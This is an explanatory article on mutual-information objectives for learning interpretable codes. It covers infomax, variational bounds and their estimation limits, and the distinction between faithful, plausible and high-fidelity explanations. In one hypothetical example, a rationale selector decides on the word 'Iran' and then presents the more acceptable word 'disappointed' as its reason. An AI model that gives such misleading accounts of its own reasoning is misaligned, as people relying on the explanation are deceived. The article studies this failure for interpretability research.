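# Mutual-information objectives for interpretable representations, and whether the explanations they produce are faithful

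## Mutual information, learned codes and faithful explanations

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Since the 1980s, researchers in neuroscience and machine learning have also used it as an objective, looking for the network whose output carries the most information about its input. Later work used the same objective to explain what a trained model does, on the reasoning that if one can recover the original from a short message, the message must in some sense describe it. Whether the description is faithful to the model is a separate question with its own terminology.

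### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits; the natural logarithm gives it in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely outcomes have two, and a certainty has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

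I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [ p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) ]

The sum on the right compares how often x and z occur together with how often they would if X and Z were independent. It is zero when X and Z are independent, and swapping them does not change it.

Suppose a program receives a picture of a cat, a dog, a car or a bus, each equally often, and puts out a single symbol, 0 or 1. It mostly sends 0 for animals and 1 for vehicles, but errs one time in five. The joint probabilities are:

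| Picture (X) | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Bus | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Before the symbol arrives, the uncertainty about the picture is two bits. After a 0, the four pictures have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.72 bits. By symmetry, the entropy after a 1 is the same. So I(X;Z) = 2 − 1.72 = 0.28 bits. Summing cell by cell gives the same result, since each of the four large cells adds 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.125), about 0.136, and each of the four small ones subtracts about 0.066. Without errors the program would deliver one bit, so an error rate of one in five removes nearly three quarters of the information.

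The information that any code Z carries about its input X cannot exceed the code's entropy, so I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z). With K possible messages, that entropy is at most log₂ K bits. The pictures above hold two bits, but a binary symbol can convey at most one of them, however good the program is.

The other limit is the data-processing inequality. If one step turns X into Z, and a second step turns Z into W using only Z, then I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z), so the second step can lose information about X but cannot add any. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) applies both limits to a network that sorts stimuli into categories. Neural activity carries at most as much information about the category as the stimulus does, and the stimulus carries at most the entropy of the category. The inequality also applies to explanations. If a system writes an explanation using only a network's internal state, the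 explanation cannot contain more information about the network's input than that state does. Any further detail comes from the system's background knowledge.

### Codes, and the hope behind infomax

An encoder turns an input into a code, which is shorter than the input or arranged differently. A decoder rebuilds the input from the code or predicts something else from it. *Learning Abstract Representations through Lossy Compression of Multi-Modal Signals* (Wilmot, Baldassarre and Triesch, 2021) describes the usual way of training the two together, the autoencoder. The encoder compresses an input of n numbers into a bottleneck of m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and the decoder is trained to restore the original n. After training, engineers often keep only the encoder.

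The hope that a good code would also be revealing predates autoencoders. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the relays along a sensory nerve pathway recode their messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here means the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. His smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y, each either firing or silent. There are 24 ways to pair the four input patterns one to one with the four output patterns, and all of them preserve the information. Barlow chose the codes that use the fewest nerve impulses on average. They represent the most common input pattern with both output fibres silent and the rarest with both firing, which leaves two possible codes.

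Now suppose A and B both fire rarely, and B almost never fires without A. The code that uses the fewest impulses on average then makes one output fibre fire exactly when only one of them fires. Nobody could describe that fibre by its response to A or B alone, because it represents a relation between them. Barlow expected a series of such stages to end in single impulses that each represent a complex feature of the scene. He compared this to a skilled writer, who evokes a whole situation with perhaps four words a second from a vocabulary of about ten thousand.

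Ralph Linsker, at IBM, reached a related principle through simulated networks. He had found that a simple learning rule, which adjusts each connection according to how the activity at its two ends correlates, made layers of model cells sensitive to contrast and to the orientation of edges. The rule did not specify edge detection, and he wondered whether it was optimising something. In *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, Linsker (1988) proposed "maximum information preservation", or infomax, the principle that the connections into a layer should develop to maximise I(X;Z), the mutual information between the layer's inputs X and outputs Z, given noise and the constraints on the cells.

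He showed what this does in a toy model. Each input is a point on a plane, noise moves the point a small distance, and the output is one of a fixed number of states, so any encoder divides the plane into regions. The objective is H(Z) − H(Z|X). If inputs are spread evenly over the plane, the first term is largest when the regions have equal areas, because all the states then occur equally often. The second term is smallest when few inputs lie near a border, where noise could move them into the wrong region, so it favours short borders. The best encoder therefore divides the plane into compact regions of equal size, or smaller ones where inputs are more frequent. In richer versions of the model, the encoder keeps whichever attributes of the input vary most relative to the noise. These attributes are "informative" only in that sense, whether or not they mean anything to a human observer.

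Barlow's principle and Linsker's agree when there is no noise. *The principles of adaptation in organisms and machines I* (2019) explains that H(Z|X) then no longer affects the choice of encoder, so maximising mutual information means maximising the entropy of the output. That entropy is higher when the output units share less information with one another, which is what Barlow wanted. *Learning Structures for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats the two as one "efficient coding" principle for networks with bounded outputs. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) credits the principle with explaining some findings about early sensory processing in the brain, but finds the picture less clear at later stages.

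### From informative to interpretable

Why would anyone expect an informative code to be readable? The best reason is scarcity. Wilmot and colleagues take the case of a favourite coffee cup that somebody both sees and touches. Only the eye gets the colour, only the hand gets the temperature, and both get the shape. If X_v is the visual signal and X_h the signal from touch, then

H(X_v, X_h) = H(X_v) + H(X_h) − I(X_v; X_h)

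so that a joint code saves exactly the mutual information between the two. Now give the code too little room for everything. The shape is worth keeping, because it helps to rebuild both signals, while the colour helps with only one. A cramped code thus tends towards shape and away from incidental detail, and shape is the sort of thing people have a concept for.

Linsker's own mathematics shows how far this falls short of a guarantee. Linsker (1989), in *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, worked out the best set of linear filters for a row of input cells. In the simplest case the information is

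I = ½ Σ ln(1 + λ_k z_k / B)

where λ_k is the strength of the input at spatial frequency k, z_k is the squared gain of the filter at that frequency, and B is the variance of the noise. The formula fixes the gains. It does not contain the phases, which determine how the frequency components line up and hence what the filter looks like. Two filters with quite different shapes can therefore be exactly as good as each other. The network has no decoder either; Linsker remarked that it neither reconstructs the input nor has any standard for a good reconstruction.

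Linsker returned to the problem in *Deriving Receptive Fields Using An Optimal Encoding Criterion* (1992), with inputs made of localised bumps along a model retina of 64 cells. One optimal filter responded to a small neighbourhood and another was spread over the whole retina. Both scored equally under infomax, though a person reading the outputs would much prefer the first. To make the local filter score higher, Linsker had to add a small cubic term to the cells' response, which rewards outputs that are occasionally large. The readable solution therefore depended on a choice about the network as well as the information objective.

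In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) withdrew part of the proposal he had made forty years earlier. He still thought that the brain must discover redundancy in its input, but no longer that it should compress it away. In a compressed code, many units are typically active at once and no single unit is active only for one particular event, which makes it hard to count how often that event occurs. Ten binary units can give 1,000 states different patterns, but in the simpler of two models he cites, reliable counting needed about as many units as states, or roughly 1,000. He now argued that coding should make hidden regularities explicit and immediately recognisable. This aim differs from preserving information, since the compressed code he rejected for the brain was fully reversible.

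### Three objectives under one name

Interpretability research uses mutual information in at least three ways. In the oldest, an encoder summarises data X as a code Z, and I(X;Z) measures how much information Z carries about X. X might be an image and Z a handful of numbers, and researchers hope that each number will track something nameable, such as the width of a handwritten digit. This use doesn't require another model whose behaviour needs explaining.

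A feature selector instead aims to maximize I(X_S;Y), where Y is here the output of a model and X_S is the part of the input that the selector picks out. It therefore looks for the features that are most informative about the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) explains the common design for text, in which a selector marks some of the words and a predictor makes its decision from those words only. Researchers have generally accepted the marked words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input.

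The newest use of mutual-information objectives is on an activation h, the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer and position while it processes an input. An encoder turns h into a code Z, and the objective is I(h;Z). In a natural language autoencoder, the code is ordinary text, from which a second language model rebuilds the vector. Compression can arguably count as explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow philosophers who tie understanding to the ability to reproduce observations from something more concise. They add that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original file. An explanation therefore has to compress in a way that helps somebody understand.

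Maximising I(X_S;Y) favours agreement with a model's outputs, whereas maximising I(h;Z) favours preserving the information present at one layer of the model, whether or not later layers used it. Researchers can seldom compute either quantity exactly, so they mostly train on variational bounds, which are computable and provably lie on one side of the true value. A high score on either quantity does not by itself establish what the code means.

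### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates qualities of an explanation that authors often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. Fidelity is how well the explanation reproduces the model's decisions. If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules, fidelity can be reported as an accuracy score. Otherwise, people can try to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. The terms are not standard, and other authors use "descriptive accuracy", "trustworthiness" or "explainability" to mean something close to faithfulness.

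A street lamp comes on at dusk and goes off at dawn. It runs on a clock that the council has loaded with the year's sunset times, but a resident believes that a sensor on the pole reacts to the fading light. The resident's explanation predicts the lamp correctly every day of the year, so its fidelity over that record is perfect. It is also plausible, since plenty of lamps do work that way, but it is unfaithful because there is no sensor. The error has no consequences until somebody intervenes. If an electrician covers the top of the pole at noon to test the bulb, the explanation predicts that the lamp will come on, but it will stay off.

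The same mistake is possible with language models. In their 2021 paper, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector marks "disappointed", and the predictor, which receives only that word, outputs a negative verdict. But the selector had already classified the review as negative because of the word "Iran", which it associated with bad reviews, and then passed on a more acceptable word that would produce the same verdict. If the review had said "Hawaii" instead of "Iran", the verdict would have been positive. The marked word predicts the output, and the predictor did use it, but it isn't the reason for the verdict.

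An explanation that fails a fidelity test, by yielding different outputs from the model, must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere. Passing the test shows that the explanation is right only if we also assume that systems which make the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much evaluation work relies on this assumption, but the street lamp is a counterexample.

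Human judges can assess whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another of their hypothetical cases, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation warns them of errors, but none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its decision.

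Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more exact definition for neural networks. An explanation that describes a computation step by step implies what the intermediate results should be. It is "explanatorily faithful" over a given range of inputs to the extent that those results match the model's activations at each layer. They contrast this with "behavioural" faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs and so amounts to fidelity.

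Both papers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that practically every method would fail a strict yes-or-no test. They would prefer that researchers establish where an explanation is faithful enough to use. The same method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for inputs outside it.

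## Making mutual information trainable

Four kinds of picture and two symbols make only eight combinations, so their mutual information is easy to calculate by hand. But an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10²³⁶, and even a large dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them. Text has the same problem. Activations are continuous, so two samples are almost never identical, and we can't estimate probabilities by counting how often each value occurs. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) describes a similar problem in brain recordings, where the number of possible responses grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

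Mutual information is usually hard to compute even when the encoder is known. It can also be written as H(Z) − H(Z|X), and knowing the encoder is usually enough to compute the second term. The first term depends on the overall distribution of codes, a mixture with one component for every possible input. The entropy of such a mixture has no simple formula outside a few special cases, such as Gaussian data sent through a Gaussian channel. Researchers therefore optimise something else, usually a variational bound.

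### A lower bound from a decoder

The most widely used bound dates from 2003, when Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, proposed it as a practical training objective. It starts from the definition of mutual information (logarithms from here on are natural, so the units are nats unless stated otherwise):

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(X) + E[log p(x|z)]

E is the average over inputs x and the codes z that the encoder gives them. The troublesome part is p(x|z), the true probability of each input given the code, because computing it means inverting the encoder over the whole data distribution. Barber and Agakov put a decoder q(x|z) in its place, which can be any distribution over inputs that is easy to compute. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm gives

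E[log p(x|z)] = E[log q(x|z)] + E[log( p(x|z) / q(x|z) )]

The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Dropping it can therefore only make the right-hand side smaller:

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|z)]

This is the Barber–Agakov bound. It falls short of the mutual information by exactly the dropped KL divergence, so a better decoder tightens the bound and a perfect one makes it exact.

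In the earlier example of animal and vehicle pictures, a decoder that outputs the true probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 when the code is 0) recovers the full 0.28 bits. If the decoder is overconfident and outputs 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, the bound drops to 0.21 bits. With 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, it drops to −0.15 bits, which is still a correct lower bound but useless. The code is the same in all three cases, so a low bound can mean either an uninformative code or a poor decoder.

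We don't know H(X) for images or activations, so we can't calculate the bound's value. Training doesn't need that value, because H(X) depends only on the data, not on the encoder or decoder, and so drops out of every gradient. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that we can also still compare how much two codes reveal about the same data. The comparison is only as reliable as the decoders, because a better decoder gives its code an advantage.

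Barber and Agakov alternated between improving the encoder with the decoder held fixed and refitting the decoder. In one test, they compressed 30 images of handwritten ones and eights, each with 196 pixels, into seven noisy binary units and got reasonable reconstructions. Two of the eights had almost the same code, differing mainly in how often the fifth unit fired. This difference appeared in the reconstruction as a larger bottom loop. Interpretability researchers hope to find units that match visible features in this way, but the objective did not require it.

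### Reconstruction error as information

Suppose that x has n coordinates and that the decoder outputs a best guess g(z) surrounded by Gaussian uncertainty of the same fixed variance σ² in every direction. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a squared distance plus a constant:

log q(x|z) = −‖x − g(z)‖² / (2σ²) − (n/2) log(2πσ²)

Substituting this into the bound gives

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) − (n/2) log(2πσ²) − E‖x − g(z)‖² / (2σ²)

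Only the last term depends on the encoder or on the guess. Maximising the bound therefore means minimising the average squared reconstruction error, as in an ordinary autoencoder. With σ² also fitted to the errors, halving the squared error raises the bound by half a bit per coordinate. The same inequality, with different choices of X and Z, underlies InfoGAN, which recovers a short code from a generated image, and natural language autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from text.

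The equivalence relies on a Gaussian of fixed variance, which is a crude model of what remains uncertain once the code is known. Barber and Agakov call autoencoders a suboptimal special case of information maximisation for this reason. They illustrate the point with principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data onto the directions that minimise squared error. In their example, the data are points in a plane, and each must be reduced to one number. PCA keeps the vertical position because the points differ more in that direction, so keeping it gives the smaller squared error. This leaves a lot of uncertainty about which point it was, whereas the horizontal position varies less but would have identified the point exactly.

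### Bounds that need no decoder

A decoder has to model everything about x that the code doesn't specify. This is manageable when x is a short vector, but Poole and colleagues note that it becomes hard when x is something like video. Several later methods avoid this by scoring pairs instead of reconstructing inputs.

They share a principle that Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, set out in general form. Take any non-negative function r(x,z) whose average is 1 over mismatched pairs, meaning an input combined with a code drawn independently of it. Then

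I(X;Z) ≥ E[log r(x,z)]

where the average runs over true pairs. The best possible r is the ratio p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z)), which compares how often x and z occur together with how often they would by chance. Barber and Agakov's bound fits the pattern, with r = q(x|z)/p(x). The alternatives differ in how they keep the average at 1.

Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It takes a batch of N true pairs and a network called a critic, which gives a score f(x,z) to every combination of an input and a code. The task is to pick out each input's own code from the N in the batch. Here r is the exponential of the score divided by its average over the batch:

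I(X;Z) ≥ E[ (1/N) Σᵢ log( exp f(xᵢ,zᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ,zⱼ) ) ) ]

The bound equals log N minus the critic's classification loss. The original derivation used an approximation, but Poole and colleagues later proved that the bound holds without it.

A classification loss cannot fall below zero, so the estimate cannot exceed log N. With a batch of 1,024, the estimate is at most 10 bits, however much information the code contains. Intuitively, always picking the right item out of 1,024 demonstrates only 10 bits of knowledge about it. An estimate of 20 bits requires a batch of over a million. Computation can grow faster than the batch size, because a critic that processes each input and code jointly must score N² combinations.

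MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, has no such ceiling. Ishmael Belghazi and colleagues, in *MINE* (2018), train a "statistics network" T(x,z) to maximise the right-hand side of

I(X;Z) ≥ E_true[T(x,z)] − log E_mismatched[exp T(x,z)]

MINE's lower bound on mutual information is valid if both averages in it are exact. In practice, MINE estimates them from a batch, and the logarithm of a batch average is too low on average. Subtracting it makes the result too high, so MINE's estimate can exceed the true value. Belghazi and colleagues correct the gradients with a running average over batches. Poole and colleagues showed that the corrected gradients belong to a different lower bound, but that MINE's estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

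Deep InfoMax, which Devon Hjelm and colleagues published in 2018, applies pair scoring within a single image. One network produces both a summary of the whole image and local features of its patches, taken from different layers (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019, *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*). Training maximises the estimated information between the two. By the data-processing inequality, this information cannot exceed what the summary and the local features together carry about the image, so the objective is a lower bound on Linsker's infomax. The critic is an ordinary classifier trained to separate matching from mismatched pairs. Song and Ermon note that its training loss is not a lower bound on mutual information, although its output estimates the ratio r.

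### An upper bound on what a code carries

An information bottleneck needs a bound in the other direction as well. Its aim is a code that keeps what matters for a target Y, such as the label of an image, and little else:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes information about the input in the code. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the objective in 1999, and *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made it trainable for neural networks. A Barber–Agakov decoder q(y|z), which predicts the target from the code, gives a lower bound on the first term. The second term needs an upper bound, because training could push a lower bound down while the true information stayed high.

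Alemi and colleagues use an upper bound instead. The encoder's distribution p(z|x) is available, but the overall distribution of codes p(z) is not, so they replace it with a simple fixed distribution r(z). The derivation mirrors the earlier one:

I(X;Z) = E[KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )] − KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) ) ≤ E[KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )]

*Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) gives the usual Gaussian version. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance s² for each coordinate of the code, r(z) is a standard normal distribution, and the program samples the code by adding noise to the mean. Each coordinate adds ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats to the penalty. A coordinate that always has mean 0 and variance 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to it.

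The bound can be loose. Suppose that a coordinate records a single yes-or-no fact, with mean 2 for yes, mean −2 for no and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the answers are equally likely, the coordinate carries almost exactly one bit, but the formula gives 3.3 bits because codes clustered around 2 and −2 do not follow a standard normal distribution. A small upper bound is still strong evidence that a code holds little information, since a code with an upper bound of two bits cannot hold ten. Lower bounds such as InfoNCE can only show that a code holds at least a certain amount.

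### How few bits a sample can certify

InfoNCE's ceiling might seem to be a flaw of one method. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that something like it applies to every method. Suppose that a procedure takes N samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. Then, for any N of at least 50, that number will be no more than

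2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. A million samples can thus certify about 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. If you draw N items from an enormous population, you will probably see no repeats, but the same is true of a population of only a few times N² items. The sample therefore gives you no reliable way to distinguish the two, although the smaller population has an entropy of only about 2 ln N. A procedure whose lower bound on entropy must hold for every distribution has to allow for the smaller population, so it can certify no more than about 2 ln N for either. The same limit applies to mutual information, because mutual information cannot exceed entropy.

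Belghazi and colleagues claimed that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality in the proof. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later derived error bounds for MINE that account for the finite size of the network. These bounds are compatible with the impossibility theorem, which rules out only guarantees that hold for all distributions.

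McAllester and Stratos also offered an alternative without a guarantee. They train one model to predict X alone and another to predict X given Z, and take the difference between their losses. In effect this is Barber and Agakov's bound with an estimate in place of the unknown H(X). That estimate tends to be too high, so the result is no longer a lower bound. They compared it with other estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which the exact answer is known, using batches of 128. All figures are in nats:

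| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE's estimates go no higher than 4.85, the natural logarithm of 128. The comparison overstates every method's accuracy, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one to come as close as possible to the known answer. On real text, their estimator gave about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, which should share no information, it gave slightly negative values. Mutual information cannot be negative, but these values were reassuringly close to zero.

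Estimators without InfoNCE's ceiling have trouble with variance instead. Song and Ermon analysed MINE and a relative of it, NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), which avoids the logarithm of an average. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of an NWJ estimate from n mismatched pairs is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information in nats. For 10 nats and a batch of 128, the standard deviation is at least 13 nats, more than the quantity itself. The same limit holds for MINE as batches become large. Both methods average an exponential, and most of that average comes from rare mismatched pairs that look like true ones. Most batches contain none. Song and Ermon's own estimator caps the exponential, which cut the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude in one benchmark, at the cost of some bias and of the guarantee.

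A biased estimator could still be a good training signal if its errors were consistent, for example if it were always off by the same factor. Song and Ermon devised three tests of this consistency. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when the data are processed further, and should double for two independent copies of the same problem. They ran the tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), estimating how much the top rows of an image reveal about the whole.

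None of the methods passed all three tests. The estimator built from generative models of the data passed the doubling test almost perfectly but gave nonzero estimates for independent variables. The critic-based methods, including InfoNCE and MINE, correctly gave zero for independent variables but failed the doubling test. When most of each image was visible, they gave about the same estimate for two independent images as for one. Song and Ermon concluded that optimising such estimates may have little to do with optimising mutual information.

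Work from 2025 and 2026 has made estimation more reliable by assuming more about the data. Abdelaleem and Martini (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, show that neural estimators can be trusted when a few hidden variables account for the dependence between X and Z. On synthetic data of this kind, the estimators needed as few as 256 samples in 500 dimensions. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* assumes that neurons respond independently of one another given the stimulus, which makes estimation tractable for much larger populations. These results do not establish whether either assumption suits the activations of a language model.

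*MIST* (2025) instead trains a network to output estimates directly. It roughly passes Song and Ermon's independence test but fails the other two, and the paper describes the reliability of estimators during optimisation as an open challenge. Estimators are harder to rely on in optimisation than in measurement because training changes the encoder to raise the estimate, and those changes can exploit the estimator's errors.

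### Do tighter bounds give better codes?

Tschannen and colleagues asked whether mutual information explains the success of methods such as InfoNCE and Deep InfoMax. They cut MNIST digits in half and trained two encoders, one for the top and one for the bottom, to maximise the estimated mutual information between their codes. To judge the top half's code, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the digit from it alone. The same kind of classifier trained on raw pixels scored about 85%, and networks trained directly on the labels reached about 94%.

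Tschannen and colleagues first used encoders that were invertible by design, so no information was lost and the true mutual information was at its maximum throughout training. The estimate and the classifier's accuracy still rose during training, so something other than mutual information was improving the codes. They then trained an encoder of the same design to make the classifier's job as hard as possible. The classifier did worse on its codes than on raw pixels, even though the true mutual information was still at its maximum. A losslessly compressed image file also keeps all the information in the picture, but it is probably harder for a linear classifier to use than the pixels are.

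In another experiment, the encoders could discard information. Each began by copying its input almost exactly, and the researchers added the same random noise to both halves of the image. Because the halves shared this noise, it counted towards their mutual information, and an encoder that maximised it would have kept the noise. Instead, the encoders suppressed much of the noise and became steadily harder to invert, while the mutual information estimate and the accuracy both rose.

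The tightness of the bound did not predict the quality of the codes either. A more flexible critic can approximate the ideal r more closely and so tighten the bound. With the NWJ bound, the most flexible of three critics reached a higher value than the simpler ones, but its codes barely beat raw pixels. The simplest critic produced the best codes, although it had the loosest bound. The researchers also trained convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, and fully connected networks to reach exactly the same value of the bound. The convolutional networks clearly outperformed the fully connected ones, even though the two kinds had been equally accurate when trained on the labels.

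These were small experiments on one dataset, and "better" meant only that a linear classifier could read off the digit, which is a narrower property than being readable to a person. But the invertible encoders show that codes with identical mutual information can differ greatly in how usable they are, and that argument doesn't depend on the dataset.

Tschannen and colleagues suggest that InfoNCE works because it pulls the codes of related inputs together and pushes those of unrelated inputs apart, as older methods for learning distances between examples do. This would also explain why some practitioners get better results with batches of dependent pairs, even though InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information only if the pairs are independent. Van den Oord and colleagues found that their speech model learned more when the wrong answers came from the same speaker as the right one, which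 makes the task harder but also makes the pairs dependent. In a synthetic test with dependent pairs, Tschannen and colleagues found that the InfoNCE estimate exceeded the true mutual information.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE should not count as a valid estimator of mutual information and propose a small modification that makes it accurate. The modified version gave the most accurate estimates of the methods they compared, but its representations were no better on downstream tasks.

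## Why a high score does not settle what a code means

Even if we could compute I(X;Z) exactly, we would not know from its value alone which part of a code corresponds to which fact, whether the model uses that fact, or whether a message means what it appears to mean. All three gaps appear in examples small enough to check by hand.

### Relabelling

Applying an invertible function to a code does not change its mutual information with the input. If W = g(Z), the data-processing inequality gives I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z). If g is invertible, Z is also a function of W, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;W) and the two are equal. *MIM4DD* (2023), a paper on replacing large training sets with small synthetic ones, proves the same result for continuous variables by showing that a smooth invertible map rescales p(x,z) and p(z) by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z)).

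Consider pictures of a square that vary only in size, A, and brightness, B. The two factors are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. An encoder outputs Z₁, which is A plus a little Gaussian noise, and Z₂, which is B plus independent noise of the same kind. (Without noise, a continuous code could carry infinite information.) If the noise has variance 1/15, each coordinate carries ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits about its own factor and nothing about the other, which makes 4 bits in total. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

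W₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂) / √2  W₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂) / √2

Anyone can recover Z₁ and Z₂ by adding and subtracting again, so the rotated code still carries 4 bits. But W₁ now mixes size with brightness. For a reader who wants to know the size, half of the signal's variance comes from brightness and acts as noise, so W₁ carries only

½ log₂( 1 + ½ / (½ + 1/15) ) = 0.46 bits

about A. It carries the same amount about B, and so does W₂. No coordinate matches a factor any more, although the code as a whole has lost nothing.

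A researcher also could not detect the rotation from the codes alone. Rotating two independent Gaussian coordinates with the same variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A later theorem about disentanglement, the attempt to learn one coordinate per factor, extends this result well beyond Gaussians. The invertible encoders that Tschannen and colleagues trained to make a linear classifier fail change the codes more than a rotation does.

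### Presence without use

A code can also hold information that a model ignores. Suppose a model has two input bits, X₁ and X₂, that are always equal and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs Y = X₁. Knowing either bit removes all uncertainty about the output, so I(X₁;Y) = I(X₂;Y) = 1 bit. But changing X₂ alone has no effect on the output, because the model uses only X₁. Conditional mutual information, which measures how much one variable adds when another is already known, doesn't distinguish the two bits either. Once one bit is known, the other adds nothing, so I(X₁;Y|X₂) and I(X₂;Y|X₁) are both zero.

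Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to criticise a common way of giving features credit for an output. A feature's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time. Suppose both bits are 1, so that the output is 1, compared with an average of ½. If "revealing" X₂ means observing it, revealing it first raises the expected output to 1, because X₂ = 1 implies X₁ = 1. Revealing it after X₁ adds nothing, so its average credit is ¼, the same as that of X₁. If "revealing" X₂ means setting it to 1 while X₁ varies as usual, the expected output stays at ½, so X₂ gets no credit and X₁ gets all of it.

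Janzing and colleagues argue that the second version is correct, because the question is what the algorithm does with its inputs. But this version tests the model on pairs such as (0,1), which never occur in the data, and a real network may behave oddly on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

The opposite failure is also possible. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let the model output X₁ XOR X₂, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match:

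| X₁ | X₂ | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of X₁, so X₁ alone carries 0 bits about the output. The same is true of X₂. Together they carry 1 bit, and changing either one always flips the output. A selector limited to one feature would score X₁ no higher than a random bit the model does not use.

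Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, call the information in the duplicate bits redundant and the information in the XOR bits synergistic. Information that only one source provides is unique. Most cases mix these types. Suppose that S is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, that R₁ reveals only whether S is 2, and that R₂ reveals only whether S is 1. Together they determine S, so they provide 1.58 bits about it. Williams and Beer's method divides this into 0.58 redundant bits, 0.33 unique to each source and 0.33 synergistic. Researchers still disagree about how to define these parts. Any such decomposition depends only on how often values occur together, so it can't show which of two duplicates a model reads.

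We can know that a network uses both bits without knowing how it combines them. For one small network trained to compute XOR, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counted 45,702 accounts of which logic gates the network implements and where, most of them incompatible with one another.

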